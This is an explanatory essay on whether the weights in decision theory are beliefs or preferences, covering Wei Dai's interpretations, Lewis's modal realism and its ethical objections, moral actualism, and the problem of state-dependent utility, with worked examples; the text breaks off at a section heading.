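# Does the moral relevance of a possible world depend on the agent's preferences?

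## What does it mean for a possible world to matter?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The usual method is to list the possible worlds, or ways the world might be, judge how well each act would turn out in each one, and add up the results after multiplying each by a weight that sets how much that world counts. These weights are usually called probabilities, but philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what they are. Some take a weight to be a fact about a world, such as how likely or how real it is. Others hold that it is part of the agent's preferences, so that a world matters more only because the agent cares more about what happens there.

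### An umbrella and two kinds of weather

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker has to decide whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to the walker, staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. These numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is by the agent's own values. Rain has a weight of 0.6 and dry weather a weight of 0.4.

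| | It rains (0.6) | It stays dry (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Neither act wins in both columns. The umbrella makes the walker 5 better off in the rain and 5 worse off in the dry, so the utilities alone cannot settle the matter. Any rule for choosing has to fix how a gain in one column trades against a loss in the other. "Treat both columns alike" fixes it (and produces a tie). So does "prepare for the worst", which lets the rainy column decide alone. The standard rule is to multiply weight by utility and add:

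value of an act = the sum, over all worlds, of (weight of the world × utility of what the act leads to there)

The weighted sum for taking the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. The sum for leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If rain had a weight below 0.5, the walker should leave it. Philosophers have proposed rival rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in a companion entry, but the puzzle about weights is easiest to see in a simple weighted sum.

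The advice also changes if the weights stay the same but the utilities change. If the same three outcomes have utilities of 8, 4 and 2, with the order of preference unchanged, leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. Most decision theorists today regard the utilities as a record of what the agent prefers, but whether the weights are too is disputed.

### Worlds, priors and measures

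A possible world is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with a woman at her desk. The desk is in a house, the house is in a city, and so on out through the solar system and the galaxy until nothing remains outside. That all-inclusive situation is the actual world. Each complete way things might have gone instead, with a battle lost rather than won or a star that never gave light, is another possible world. "It rains" covers the countless worlds in which this walker has a wet afternoon, and the 0.6 in the table is their total weight.

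A prior is the set of weights an agent assigns to possible worlds before it has observed anything. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives an example in which only the prior favours one prediction over another. On 31 May 2026, the record of daily sunrises was equally consistent with worlds where the sun always rises and worlds whose laws make it rise until 1 June of that year and never again. Anyone who confidently expected another sunrise was relying on a prior that gave the second kind of world very little weight.

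Updating is what an agent does to its prior when an observation comes in: it sets the weight of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1. Suppose the walker starts with these weights:

- 0.3 on worlds with dark clouds in the morning and rain later;
- 0.2 on worlds with dark clouds and no rain;
- 0.1 on worlds with a clear morning and rain later;
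- 0.4 on worlds with a clear morning and no rain.

Rain has a prior weight of 0.4, so leaving the umbrella at home beats taking it, 6 to 5. When the walker sees dark clouds, the weights of the two clear-morning worlds drop to zero. The weight of the cloudy world with rain rises from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and that of the cloudy world without rain rises from 0.2 to 0.4. These are the weights in the table, and they mean the walker should now take the umbrella.

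Four groups of worlds are easy to weigh against each other. If there are infinitely many worlds, the agent needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of worlds. Suppose we label the worlds with the numbers from 0 to 1, one world for each number, and let the size of a set be its length. The weights then depend on which labelling we choose, even though the rule looks even-handed. The worlds between 0 and 0.5 weigh one half. If we relabel each world with the square of its old number, the same worlds lie between 0 and 0.25, and the same rule gives them only a quarter.

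### Wei Dai's four readings

The weighted sum works whatever the weights stand for. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility lists the usual candidates: an agent's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) set out four interpretations of weights on whole worlds, each of which he had considered or held at some point.

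1. Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights are how real each one is. On the forum this supposed quantity goes by the name of "reality fluid".
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are how much I care about each.

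On the first reading, the 0.6 that the walker assigns to rain is their confidence that the one real world is rainy. On the fourth, walkers exist in both rainy and dry worlds, and 0.6 is the share of concern that goes to those in the rain.

Wei Dai calls the first reading the mainstream view and raises three objections to it. It seems arbitrary that one world rather than another should be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so if only one is real, anyone alive is extraordinarily lucky. And we have no information about the process that picked the real world, so we have nothing to base a prior on.

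The second reading removes the lucky draw, since every world is real and the living ones have people in them. But an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another, and it cannot give them all the same weight. Wei Dai's example was one world for each whole number. Equal weights cannot add up to 1, because the total is infinite if each weight is positive, however tiny, and zero if each is zero. Weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on do add up to 1, but the agent has no reason to give any particular world the half. Another forum member, Yvain, suggested going down to the finest details of how matter might be arranged and weighting those arrangements equally, much as two coin flips have four equally weighted results. This works only if the number of arrangements is finite, which an agent that has observed nothing cannot know.

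Wei Dai raised two of the same objections to the third reading as to the first. He said that the choice of which worlds are more real seems arbitrary, and that before making any observations we have no information about whatever determines how real each world is. He also admitted he was unsure what it means for one world to be more real than another.

The general argument behind all of this is that a prior should express total ignorance, because it comes before every observation, but any particular set of weights contains information that anyone could learn by looking at them. Wei Dai's example is a prior based on the output of a computer fed with random input. That prior contains information about which computer was used, and the source of that information is unexplained. One might reply that people do know something before they observe anything, because evolution built useful expectations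 into their genes. Wei Dai answers that this only moves the problem back, because inherited expectations deserve trust only if evolution worked roughly like an agent that updates, in which case evolution needed a prior too.

The fourth reading is as arbitrary as the others, but Wei Dai leans towards it because the arbitrariness does the least harm there. A belief about which world is real ought to match something, so a belief picked for no reason is a bad one, whereas an agent is perhaps "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He acknowledges that the reading adds another hard problem to the unsolved ones about values, and that it may stay unsolved. In the discussion, he accepted that moral philosophy, which already has to choose the right utilities, would also have to choose the prior. He added that arguments about values do exist, even if they are much weaker than arguments about rationality.

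His second reason is that caring fits well with updateless decision theory, which he had proposed shortly before. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it observes, without rescaling its weights. In the umbrella case this leads to the same action as updating. By the prior weights above, the policy "take it under dark clouds, leave it under a clear sky" scores 6.5, against 6 for always leaving it and 5 for always taking it, so the updateless walker who sees clouds takes the umbrella, just as the updating walker does. Wei Dai thought ordinary updating was an approximation to the updateless method that works in most situations. But the updateless walker who sees the clouds still has half of the total weight on clear-morning worlds. It is more natural to call that half concern for what happens in those worlds than a belief about where the walker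 is.

This second reason has since weakened. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai wrote that he was really not sure whether updateless decision theory was on the right track. The argument from arbitrariness does not depend on that theory.

One reply rejects the starting point that three of the four readings share. According to *What a reduction of "probability" probably looks like*, probabilities arise most easily in a single deterministic world with only one possible future. If so, ordinary talk of chances is not evidence that more than one world is real. But an agent would still need a prior, and Wei Dai's complaint about priors applies to one world as much as to many.

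### What exists, where I am, and what counts

Caring about a world means giving it a high weight, so that what happens there counts for a lot in one's decisions, even if it is dreadful. A walker who takes an umbrella, for example, does so because of the worlds where it rains. Several people in the discussion misunderstood this. One objected that somebody who cares about living until tomorrow does not give zero probability to dying first, since a person who did would happily step in front of a bus. That is true, but the objector confused a world's weight with its utility.

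A commenter raised a harder case by asking what caring has to do with a coin. The reply in the thread was that giving heads a weight of one half means caring equally about the selves who will see heads and the selves who will see tails. The commenter then imagined an altruist who sees tails but still cares about the people in the heads worlds. This altruist is almost certain that the coin came up tails here, yet the heads worlds matter as much as before. The altruist therefore gives the same worlds two different numbers, and "probability" cannot refer to both.

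Asking whether a possible world matters can mean asking which worlds exist, which of them I am in, or how much each one counts when I decide what to do. An altruist can be nearly certain which world they are in and still weigh all the worlds evenly, without contradiction. Wei Dai's second and fourth readings agree about which worlds exist. They differ on whether a world's weight in the sum represents how likely I am to be in it or how much it counts in my decision. As another commenter noticed, the two readings are nearly equivalent for an agent who cares only about worlds it might be in.

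One participant pointed out that the four readings can turn into one another if the word "real" shifts its meaning, since it can mean belonging to my world, possible, likely, or important to me. Someone who says that a world is hardly real may be making a claim about what exists, or may only mean that they don't intend to bother with it.

Some weights are clearly answers to the second question. When a blackjack player wonders about the next card, the deck is already in a fixed order, and counting cards changes only the player's estimate. Explaining that estimate doesn't require a theory of caring. The dispute is about the weights that this everyday kind of ignorance doesn't explain, which are the prior over whole worlds and the importance of worlds the agent knows it is not in.

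A sceptic in the discussion asked why we need an interpretation at all if everyone makes the same choices whichever one they hold. Wei Dai answered that the interpretations suggest different ways of looking for the right prior, and different decision theories. Someone who thinks the weights are facts will look for evidence or for a principle that every rational agent must accept, while someone who thinks they are preferences will examine their own values.

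### Fact or preference

The third question has two main answers, which people were still debating in August 2026. In *PSA*, a forum post on what he calls the measure problem, Elias Schmied (2026) describes a slow debate of about two decades. One answer is an objective prior, or reality fluid, which usually favours simple worlds. Schmied attributes this view to the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The other answer is a caring measure, which he attributes to Wei Dai, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Matolcsi also takes this second view. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he describes his decisions about taking an umbrella as helping some versions of himself and hurting others, with no objective fact about which versions are more real.

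Schmied is satisfied with neither approach. The objective priors have strange consequences and depend on an arbitrary choice of computer. The caring measure seems unmotivated to him because probabilities should not depend entirely on what anybody wants. He proposes using no measure and simply adding up everything that happens in all the worlds, infinite or not. He draws on Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which gives definite values to sums that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. It does this using the hyperreal numbers, a number system where infinity plus one is larger than infinity.

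The arbitrariness returns, however, because the result of such a sum depends, as Schmied concedes, on the order of its terms, and possible worlds do not come in an order. Some hyperreal values also depend on a technical choice called an ultrafilter, roughly a decision about which positions in an endless sequence count. In a summary carried by Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls this choice underdetermined. A reader of Schmied's *A personal update on infinite ethics* illustrated its effect with the sums 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 + … and −1 + 1 − 2 + 2 − …, which differ only in that each pair of neighbours is swapped. Both sums are zero under one ultrafilter, but under another the first is infinitely larger than the second.

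## If other worlds are just as real, why care more about this one?

Wei Dai's caring interpretation assumes that every possible world is real, a view philosophers call modal realism. Its best-known defender was David Lewis. His critics asked whether anyone who believed it would still have a reason to do good here, given that somebody in another world will do it anyway.

### Lewis's worlds

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, argued that there is a world for every way a world could be. These worlds contain rocks, cities and people, and are not stories or mathematical models. Some contain talking donkeys and flying pigs, which Phillip Bricker mentions in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds* as one reason so few philosophers believe in such worlds. Nothing in one world is at any distance from anything in another, and nothing in one can cause anything in another. Each person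 lives in only one world. If I became a teacher but could have become a doctor, some other world contains a doctor very like me, whom Lewis calls my counterpart.

Lewis believed in these other worlds because the belief was useful. If the worlds exist, philosophers can define a necessary truth as one that holds in all of them and a possible truth as one that holds in at least one. In a separate essay on Lewis's book, Bricker explains the comparison with set theory, which lets mathematicians interpret all their theories. Lewis granted that usefulness doesn't settle the matter, since the worlds might raise hidden problems, or a theory that assumes less might be just as useful.

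If every world exists in the same sense, it is hard to see what makes ours the actual one. Lewis answers that "actual" works like "here". I am always right when I say that I am here, but that doesn't make the place special. Similarly, "the actual world" means the speaker's own world. A counterpart of mine who calls her world actual and mine merely possible is as correct as I am.

Bricker describes realists who believe in all the worlds but reject this account, holding that one world has a property of actuality that the others lack. Lewis objected that people in every world would think theirs was the special one, so we would have no reason to think we were the lucky ones. *Might I have been non-actual?* considers the worry that this objection is too close to an argument Lewis rejected, in which Peter Forrest and others appealed to luck to show that modal realism leads to scepticism. Alexander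 Pruss (2001), in a thesis titled *Possible Worlds*, gives a simpler reason to reject the account. Many English speakers believe in an actual God outside space and time, so they can't use "actual" to mean only what is connected to them in space and time.

### The argument for indifference

In 1974 Robert Adams asked what is wrong with bringing about evils if they will occur in some other possible world anyway. Max Cresswell points out in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) that Adams spent little more than a paragraph on the argument, but it is easy to fill in. According to modal realism, every possible good and every possible evil happens in some world, and the list of worlds could not have been different. Whether I rescue a drowning child or walk past, some counterpart of mine does the opposite. The total of good and evil across all the worlds is the same either way,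 so a person whose only moral aim was to improve that total would have no reason to do anything.

This total differs from the weighted sum in the umbrella example. Each column of the umbrella table leaves the walker's choice open and compares what would happen under each option. Lewis's worlds are complete and already include the choice, so choosing can't change any of them.

Lewis's reply begins with self-interest. Someone who wants to go on living gets no comfort from a counterpart who survives, because they want to live themselves, not just for someone to survive in some world. It would be futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, since it could not have been. In a passage quoted in sordavie's philosophy forum post *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (2004), Lewis concedes that your decision won't matter to reality as a whole, but adds that "it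 still matters to you". Cresswell compares this to buying a lottery ticket. The buyer knows that someone else will win if they don't, but they want to win it themselves.

Lewis then treats moral aims the same way. A decent person wants not to cause evil, an aim they can achieve. The evils of other worlds are "neither here nor there", because they are not that person's evils. Lewis calls such aims egocentric, but Daniel Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, warns against reading this as selfish. Concern for my family, my country or my whole planet also counts as egocentric in Lewis's sense.

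Lewis conceded that the argument works against a very pure utilitarian, who wants as much good as possible regardless of where it occurs or who gets it, and who would therefore have nothing to do. The argument does not affect a utilitarian who counts only the people of this world, and counts them all equally. Lewis had little sympathy for either. "An ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough," he wrote, and he thought it probably went too far already, because it betrays our affections for particular people.

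Cresswell finds this a strange thing to say about morality. It reminds him of people who respond to poverty abroad by saying that we are responsible for our own. That is a moral position, which others reject, and a theory of possible worlds can't establish it.

### Is relevance already relative to the agent?

Lewis makes a world's relevance depend on the agent in one sense. No world is more real than another, so nothing about my world taken by itself explains why it should get all my concern. My counterpart in another world gives all of her concern to that world, and she is not making a mistake.

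But a world's moral weight can depend on where agents are without depending on what they want. Most of us think that parents have duties to their own children even when they don't feel like it, and people might have duties to their own world in the same way. Lewis, however, held a general view of morality that he called "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Nolan summarises it as the view that what a person correctly calls good or right is a matter of that person's attitudes. If that is true, my special duty to my own world also comes from my attitudes, and somebody who cared equally about every world might not be wrong to do so.

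Even then, some of the weight an agent gives to different worlds reflects belief rather than concern. Nolan notes that Lewis also wanted rational agents to maximise expected value given their beliefs. A walker who doesn't know whether it will rain doesn't know which world they are in, and the 0.6 they give to the rainy worlds is a belief about that. Concern comes in when the walker finds out and stops counting the worlds they turn out not to be in, whereas updateless agents keep counting them.

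Pruss grants Lewis that morality is about what *I* do, then asks why it should stop at the edge of my world. He imagines a world whose history contains exactly one free choice, with everything else fixed by its laws and starting conditions. I can e-mail a dictator the words "Free Smith!" and save a prisoner I've never met on another continent, or do nothing and let him die. Exactly one other world has the same laws and start, and my counterpart there chooses the opposite. So one prisoner lives and one dies whatever I do, and both are strangers to me. The Smith in my world is connected to me in space and time, but he could be in another galaxy in the far future, and Pruss asks why "mere spatio-temporal relatedness" should "carry any ethical oomph".

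Lewis could answer that I would cause Smith's survival. Pruss replies that Lewis explains causation by what would have happened otherwise, and by that test I cause the other prisoner to live if I don't send the e-mail. Pruss adds that when strangers are in danger, who saves them matters much less than whether they live.

In a companion case, I freely choose whether to stick my finger in a light socket. It would hurt terribly and do nobody in my world any good. But if I do it, my counterpart doesn't, so a pointless act starts to look like heroic self-sacrifice. The natural objection is that nobody is better off, because one particular person gets the shock and another doesn't, and my choice only settles which of them I am. Pruss anticipates this objection and replies that it works just as well against sending the e-mail, because there too one particular prisoner lives and another dies. To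 distinguish the two cases, Lewis has to say that what happens in my world matters more to me simply because it is mine. He does say this, but it is a claim about concern, and one could believe in all his worlds without accepting it.

The forum post by sordavie raises a different tension. If causing an evil means that it doesn't happen in the nearest worlds where I act differently, then someone who wants to avoid causing evil has to think about other worlds after all. That is true, but I can think about other worlds to work out what I have caused without caring about the people in them.

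### Heller's drowning children

Mark Heller (2003) turned Adams's question into a full argument against modal realism, in a paper whose subtitle ends "how I learned to stop worrying and let the children drown". Cresswell sets out its two main cases. In the simple one, a child called Righty is drowning, and Roz is the only person who can save her, which she can easily do by rowing out. Obviously Roz must do it, and Heller says that any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

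The other case adds a second child, Lefty, who is drowning on a distant planet where only Lisa can save her. Roz and Lisa are in identical mental states. Each woman's choice first shows up as the spin of an electron in her brain, up for saving the child and down for leaving her, and a law of nature makes the two electrons have opposite spins. So if Roz saves Righty, Lefty drowns, and if Roz walks away, Lisa saves Lefty. Exactly one child lives either way, and Heller thinks Roz may have no clear obligation to save Righty. If modal realism is true, he argues, we are all always in Roz's position. He concludes that modal realism is false, since we plainly do have obligations to drowning children.

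Cresswell replies that we can say what Roz ought to do before we decide what possible worlds are. He adapts a definition from the philosopher Fred Feldman:

an agent ought to do something if, among the worlds open to the agent, there is one where the agent does it that is better than every one where the agent does not

The best world open to Roz is one where she saves Righty, so she ought to save Righty. The definition doesn't depend on whether worlds are concrete places, sets of sentences or something else, so the answer should be the same for Lewis as for his opponents.

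Cresswell also thinks that Heller has misdescribed modal realism. Heller's argument depends on the claim that if I don't save the child, someone else will save one. Modal realism implies only that my counterpart will, and in Lewis's theory that just means that I *could have* saved the child. The counterpart's rescue therefore makes me guilty instead of excusing me, because if no counterpart of mine saved the child, I could not have done so, and nobody could blame me.

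Lisa is different, because her planet is part of the actual world. Whether such a planet exists is contingent, and its existence could well affect what Roz should do. Modal realism, if true, is necessarily true, so Cresswell doesn't see how it could change anybody's obligations. He admits that Lewis may have trouble explaining how another world differs from a remote, disconnected part of this one. If Lewis can't explain it, his theory fails as a theory of possibility, and the example of the drowning children doesn't strengthen that objection.

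Cresswell's last point is that people who think other worlds are abstract have the same problem. Suppose only our world is concrete, it is dry today, and I say that if it were raining, you ought to lend your neighbour an umbrella. To judge this, we have to consider what you ought to do in a merely possible rainy world. By Adams's reasoning, you have no duty in that world, because someone lends the umbrella in some other world that is just as abstract. So no claim about what people ought to do if things were different could be true.

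I think Cresswell shows that a modal realist can have ordinary obligations. But his definition depends on which of the worlds open to an agent is best, not on the total good in all of them. Someone who cares about that total will reject the definition, and Cresswell's paper gives them no reason to care about something else.

Another question is whether a moral conviction can count against a theory of what exists. Alex Barber (2019) holds that moral opinions, however deeply held, are no evidence about empirical matters, and finds earlier discussions of whether the same is true of philosophical matters unsatisfactory. Kristie Miller considers the reverse dependence, arguing that if which acts are right depends on speculative metaphysics, then it depends on claims for which we have little or no evidence.

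### If only actual people count

Most philosophers think there is only one concrete world, so they have no counterparts in other worlds to worry about. They might say that actual people matter because they are the only people there are. This is moral actualism, which *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines as the view that we have moral reasons concerning the rights and welfare only of people who have existed, do exist or will exist.

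The view is attractive. In *What is Moral Actualism?*, Marta Bax (2023) describes Kalani, who takes a job in New York and puts off having a child. Her neighbour complains that this was bad for the baby Kalani would otherwise have had, whose life would have been good. Most of us would reply that there is no such baby.

But our choices partly determine who is actual. Caspar Hare's paper "Voices From Another World" (2007) illustrates this with a case that Bax sets out in detail. Kate has to create one of two people, Jack or Jane. Either would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer not to exist. Kate doesn't mind which she creates.

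Suppose Kate creates Jack. Then the actual people are Kate and Jack, and Jack would have been better off if she had created Jane. Jane's misery doesn't count, because Jane never exists. So Kate should have created Jane. But if she had created Jane, Jane's interests would have counted and Jack's would not, so she should have created Jack. Whichever child she creates, she acts wrongly and should have created the other. If both children would be happy, the problem reverses, and whichever child she creates is the right choice. A theory like this can't guide Kate, because she would need to know what she is going to do before she could use it to work out what she ought to do.

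Hare argues that an actualist can't say that the two acts are equally bad and that Kate may do either. Excusing the creation of Jack on the ground that Jane would have suffered just as much gives weight to Jane, who is merely possible. Hare sums up the paper on his website by saying that it sometimes matters how somebody else in your place would have fared, even if that person never exists. Gustafsson (2024) has since added a case in which a utilitarianism that counts only actual people recommends choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter.

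Bax tries to save actualism by counting only people who exist at the time of the choice. Neither Jack nor Jane exists when Kate decides, so neither has a claim on her and the contradiction goes away. But future people then have no claims on us either. Bax accepts this and suggests that we can justify conserving resources by what people alive today want for future generations, or by general moral standards that we owe to nobody in particular. To the extent that she relies on the first justification, she makes the moral relevance of future people depend on living people's preferences, which most actualists don't set out to do.

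### How a merely possible world can change the verdict

Melinda Roberts thinks the mistake was to sort people into those who matter and those who don't. In a draft of her book *Modal Ethics*, Roberts (2017) gives a case called Addition Plus, which has two groups of people. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes, and World 1 is the actual world.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
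| Original group | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Additional group | never exist | 1 | 6 |

If we know only about Worlds 1 and 2, World 2 looks better. The original group gains, and the additional people have lives barely worth living. Now suppose World 3 was also available. The additional people are at 1 in World 2 but could have been at 6 in World 3, at what Roberts considers a reasonable cost to the others. That counts against World 2, which may no longer be better than World 1. So the choice that led to the actual world may have been permissible because of how people who never exist would have fared in a world that never came about.

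Roberts says the additional people lose something by not existing in World 1, but a loss counts morally only in a world where the person who suffers it exists. The 5 points they lose in World 2 therefore count, unlike the 6 they miss out on in World 1, so she does not conclude that anyone was obliged to create them. She compares this to parents, who had no duty to create us but did have a duty to treat us well once they had.

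She also holds that a world can have this effect only if agents could have brought it about without suspending the laws of nature. Suppose doctors can save a child's life only by amputating a leg. In another possible world, magic saves both the child and the leg, but this doesn't make the amputation wrong or the outcome disappointing.

A utilitarian who simply adds up welfare won't be persuaded. If the two groups are the same size, the totals for Worlds 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 10 to 12 to 12, so World 2 beats World 1 whether or not World 3 was available. Roberts knows that it can look inconsistent for the ranking of two worlds to depend on a third, so she proposes a rule about which worlds are accessible. But even if we accept her whole theory, these worlds play a different role from the one they have in the debate about Lewis. World 3 matters because it shows what people in World 2 could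 have had, not because anyone in World 3 needs help.

### My other lives and my other copies

*Prudence* (Bricker 1980) uses possible worlds in the same way, but to compare the lives that one person could have led. Bricker pictures a tree that starts at the person's birth and forks wherever they could have acted differently. Each path through the tree is a possible world that contains a counterpart of that person. Someone has been perfectly prudent if their life went at least as well as every counterpart's.

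The standard is the person's own idea of a good life, and this can change. Bricker imagines a man who achieves every goal he set himself when young, then looks back on them in old age with disgust. To judge his life as a whole, we must combine the preferences he had at different times into a single ranking. But his choices also affect what he will come to want, so we can't just tell him to satisfy his lifelong preferences as far as possible. As with Kate, the standard for judging an act depends partly on the act itself. Bricker's answer is to compare possible lives by looking at which preferences the person would have had in each and how fully that life would have satisfied them.

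Worlds outside the tree don't affect these choices. A man who hates loud noises may prefer worlds that didn't begin with a big bang, but Bricker calls such preferences "purely idle". They show that people can care about worlds they can't reach, but don't settle how much people should care about them.

Wei Dai encountered that problem in a different way. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), he asks us to imagine that we all live in a computer simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The copies never interact and never diverge. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money and has two options. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe, or it can gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100, with a 99% chance of losing them all.

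On average one copy survives either way, so a utilitarian who gives each copy full value is indifferent, but Wei Dai would keep the one copy. He guesses that most people would too, because extra identical copies seem to add little as long as one lives on. But if modal realism is true, identical copies of me also live in other possible worlds, so by the same intuition I shouldn't much mind dying in this one. Hardly anyone feels that way. Wei Dai observes that the intuition applies less to copies in other quantum branches, and less still to copies in other possible worlds, and that we don't seem to have a theory of why.

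Lewis's reply to Adams explains why we care about dying, but not why copies seem to be better substitutes for each other when they share a world. If wanting to live is wanting something for myself, then a copy of me in another world is no comfort, and neither is a copy on the next server.

One commenter tested the intuition by adding a third option, in which the organisation turns off all the servers and spends the money on fun. The commenter still thought this was worse than the other two options, though it wouldn't be if copies elsewhere in the multiverse were enough. Another suspected that the right answer is whatever our preferences are, in all their irreducible detail, and that we should look for a way to extract them from people. Wei Dai agreed that somebody should try, but asked how we would know whether the extracted preferences were the right ones.

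## Can an agent's choices show whether a weight is a belief or a preference?

Even a complete record of an agent's choices may not show whether its weights are beliefs or preferences. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai supports the caring interpretation by noting that decision theory multiplies weights by utilities. Choices depend on the product, and many different pairs of weight and utility give the same product.

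### Two planners who always agree

Suppose exactly one of a town's two rivers will flood this year, and the town can afford one wall. A wall on the northern river would save 10 houses if that river floods, and a wall on the southern river would save 50 if that one does.

Anna gives the northern flood a probability of 0.9 and the southern flood 0.1, and she cares equally about every house. She scores the northern wall at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the southern wall at 0.1 × 50 = 5, so she builds in the north.

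Ben thinks the two floods are equally likely, but he grew up in the north of the town and values a northern house at 1.8 and a southern house at 0.2. He scores the northern wall at 0.5 × 18 = 9 and the southern wall at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he builds in the north too.

Anna and Ben will also agree about every other wall, because each northern house adds 0.9 to both their sums and each southern house adds 0.1. Both would switch to the southern wall only if it saved more than 90 houses.

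The general rule is that we can pick any positive number c(w) for each world w and make two changes:

new probability of w = c(w) × old probability of w ÷ Z

new utility of anything that happens in w = old utility ÷ c(w)

Z is the sum of c(w) × old probability over all the worlds, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. c(w) cancels out in each product of probability and utility, so every act's new score is its old score divided by Z, and the acts stay in the same order. To turn Anna's probabilities and utilities into Ben's, we set c to 5/9 for the northern flood and 5 for the southern flood, which makes Z equal to 1.

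Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that this lets us replace any set of positive probabilities with any other. If there are finitely many worlds, we can even make them all equally likely and adjust the utilities to compensate. Zero weights are ambiguous too, because someone who ignores a world may be certain that it isn't real, or may not care what happens there.

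A commenter on the forum post *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* brings up a practical version of this from finance. Traders often price assets with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which are adjusted for people's dislike of risk. An investor might think a crash has a 10% chance and value an extra dollar twice as much in a crash as otherwise. In small bets, she would behave like someone who values every dollar equally and thinks a crash has about an 18% chance.

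### How Savage got a unique probability

This seems to contradict the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that if an agent's preferences obey six axioms, exactly one set of probabilities represents its beliefs. Savage infers those probabilities from choices between bets. If you would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than when it lands tails, you must think heads is more likely. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, this works only if the prize is worth the same to you however the coin lands.

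Two of Savage's axioms seem to guarantee that. One requires an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state of the world. The other requires that an agent who prefers betting on one event to betting on another does so whatever the prize. Ben satisfies both. He would rather save more houses than fewer on either river, and he would rather bet on the northern flood whether the prize is one house or fifty. Savage's method would therefore assign him a probability of 0.9 for the northern flood, although he thinks the chance is one half.

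The axioms require Ben to rank outcomes in the same order everywhere, but they allow him to care nine times as much about all of them in the north. To get a single answer, we also have to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this assumption a convention and says it "is not implied by the axioms". Anna and Ben make identical choices, so no choice could test the assumption. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

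Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed the problem in 1990, and Baccelli adapts an example of theirs that uses two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy one franc if a certain event happens and half a franc if it doesn't, and a gambler is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to the gambler either way, the event has a probability of 1/2. In francs, the first bet pays one and the second pays half, so if we assume instead that a franc is worth the same either way, the probability is 1/3. We can't tell from the gambler's choices which currency to use.

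Describing outcomes in more detail to avoid this problem means the agent must rank impossible acts. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so Savage's theory has to treat "lemonade on a hot day" as a separate outcome. His theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that delivers lemonade on a hot day when the day is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example, based on an objection by Luce and Suppes, in which an act brings bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity.

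The difficulty is greatest for possible worlds. A world includes its whole history, so two different worlds never share a complete outcome. They can share parts, such as the rescue of a child, but people who hold the caring interpretation dispute whether the rescue counts equally in both worlds.

### What if the agent can influence the world?

Some choices would distinguish Anna from Ben. Suppose 100 houses stand beside each river, neither river has walls, and opening a sluice gate would move 0.1 of the probability of a flood from the northern river to the southern one. Anna doesn't mind whether the gate is open, because she expects to lose 100 houses either way. Ben counts a northern flood as a loss of 180 and a southern flood as a loss of 20, so he opens the gate.

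The economist Jacques Drèze developed this idea, and the usual view became that choices can separate beliefs from utilities only when the agent can influence which state comes about. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* also lets agents choose both actions and bets, and identifies the agents' probabilities from these choices.

Baccelli argues that influence isn't necessary if the agent uses a different rule for choosing. A walker might say only that the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and score each act using the figure in that range that gives it the lowest score. A bet on rain then uses 0.4 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, and a bet on dry weather uses 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather. If we multiply all the utilities in rain by 1.2, the bet on rain keeps the same score only if its weight for rain falls to 0.4 ÷ 1.2 = 1/3. Its weight for dry weather must then rise to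 2/3, so we have to multiply the utilities in dry weather by 0.9. But the same factors give the bet on dry weather weights of 0.5 and about 0.44, which don't add up to 1. No rescaling works for both bets, so we can infer the range from the walker's choices.

Both solutions assume that utilities don't depend in some special way on the combination of act and state, and choices can't verify that assumption either. Baccelli adds that the range may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty rather than belief, and that the problem remains unsolvable for an agent who simply maximises a weighted sum and has no influence.

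Drèze's solution is therefore least useful where the dispute about worlds is most serious. We can sometimes influence whether a flood happens, but nobody can make it more likely that the laws of nature are simple or that the universe began in a particular way. The worlds that a prior weights differ in these respects.

### Probabilities and desirabilities that change together

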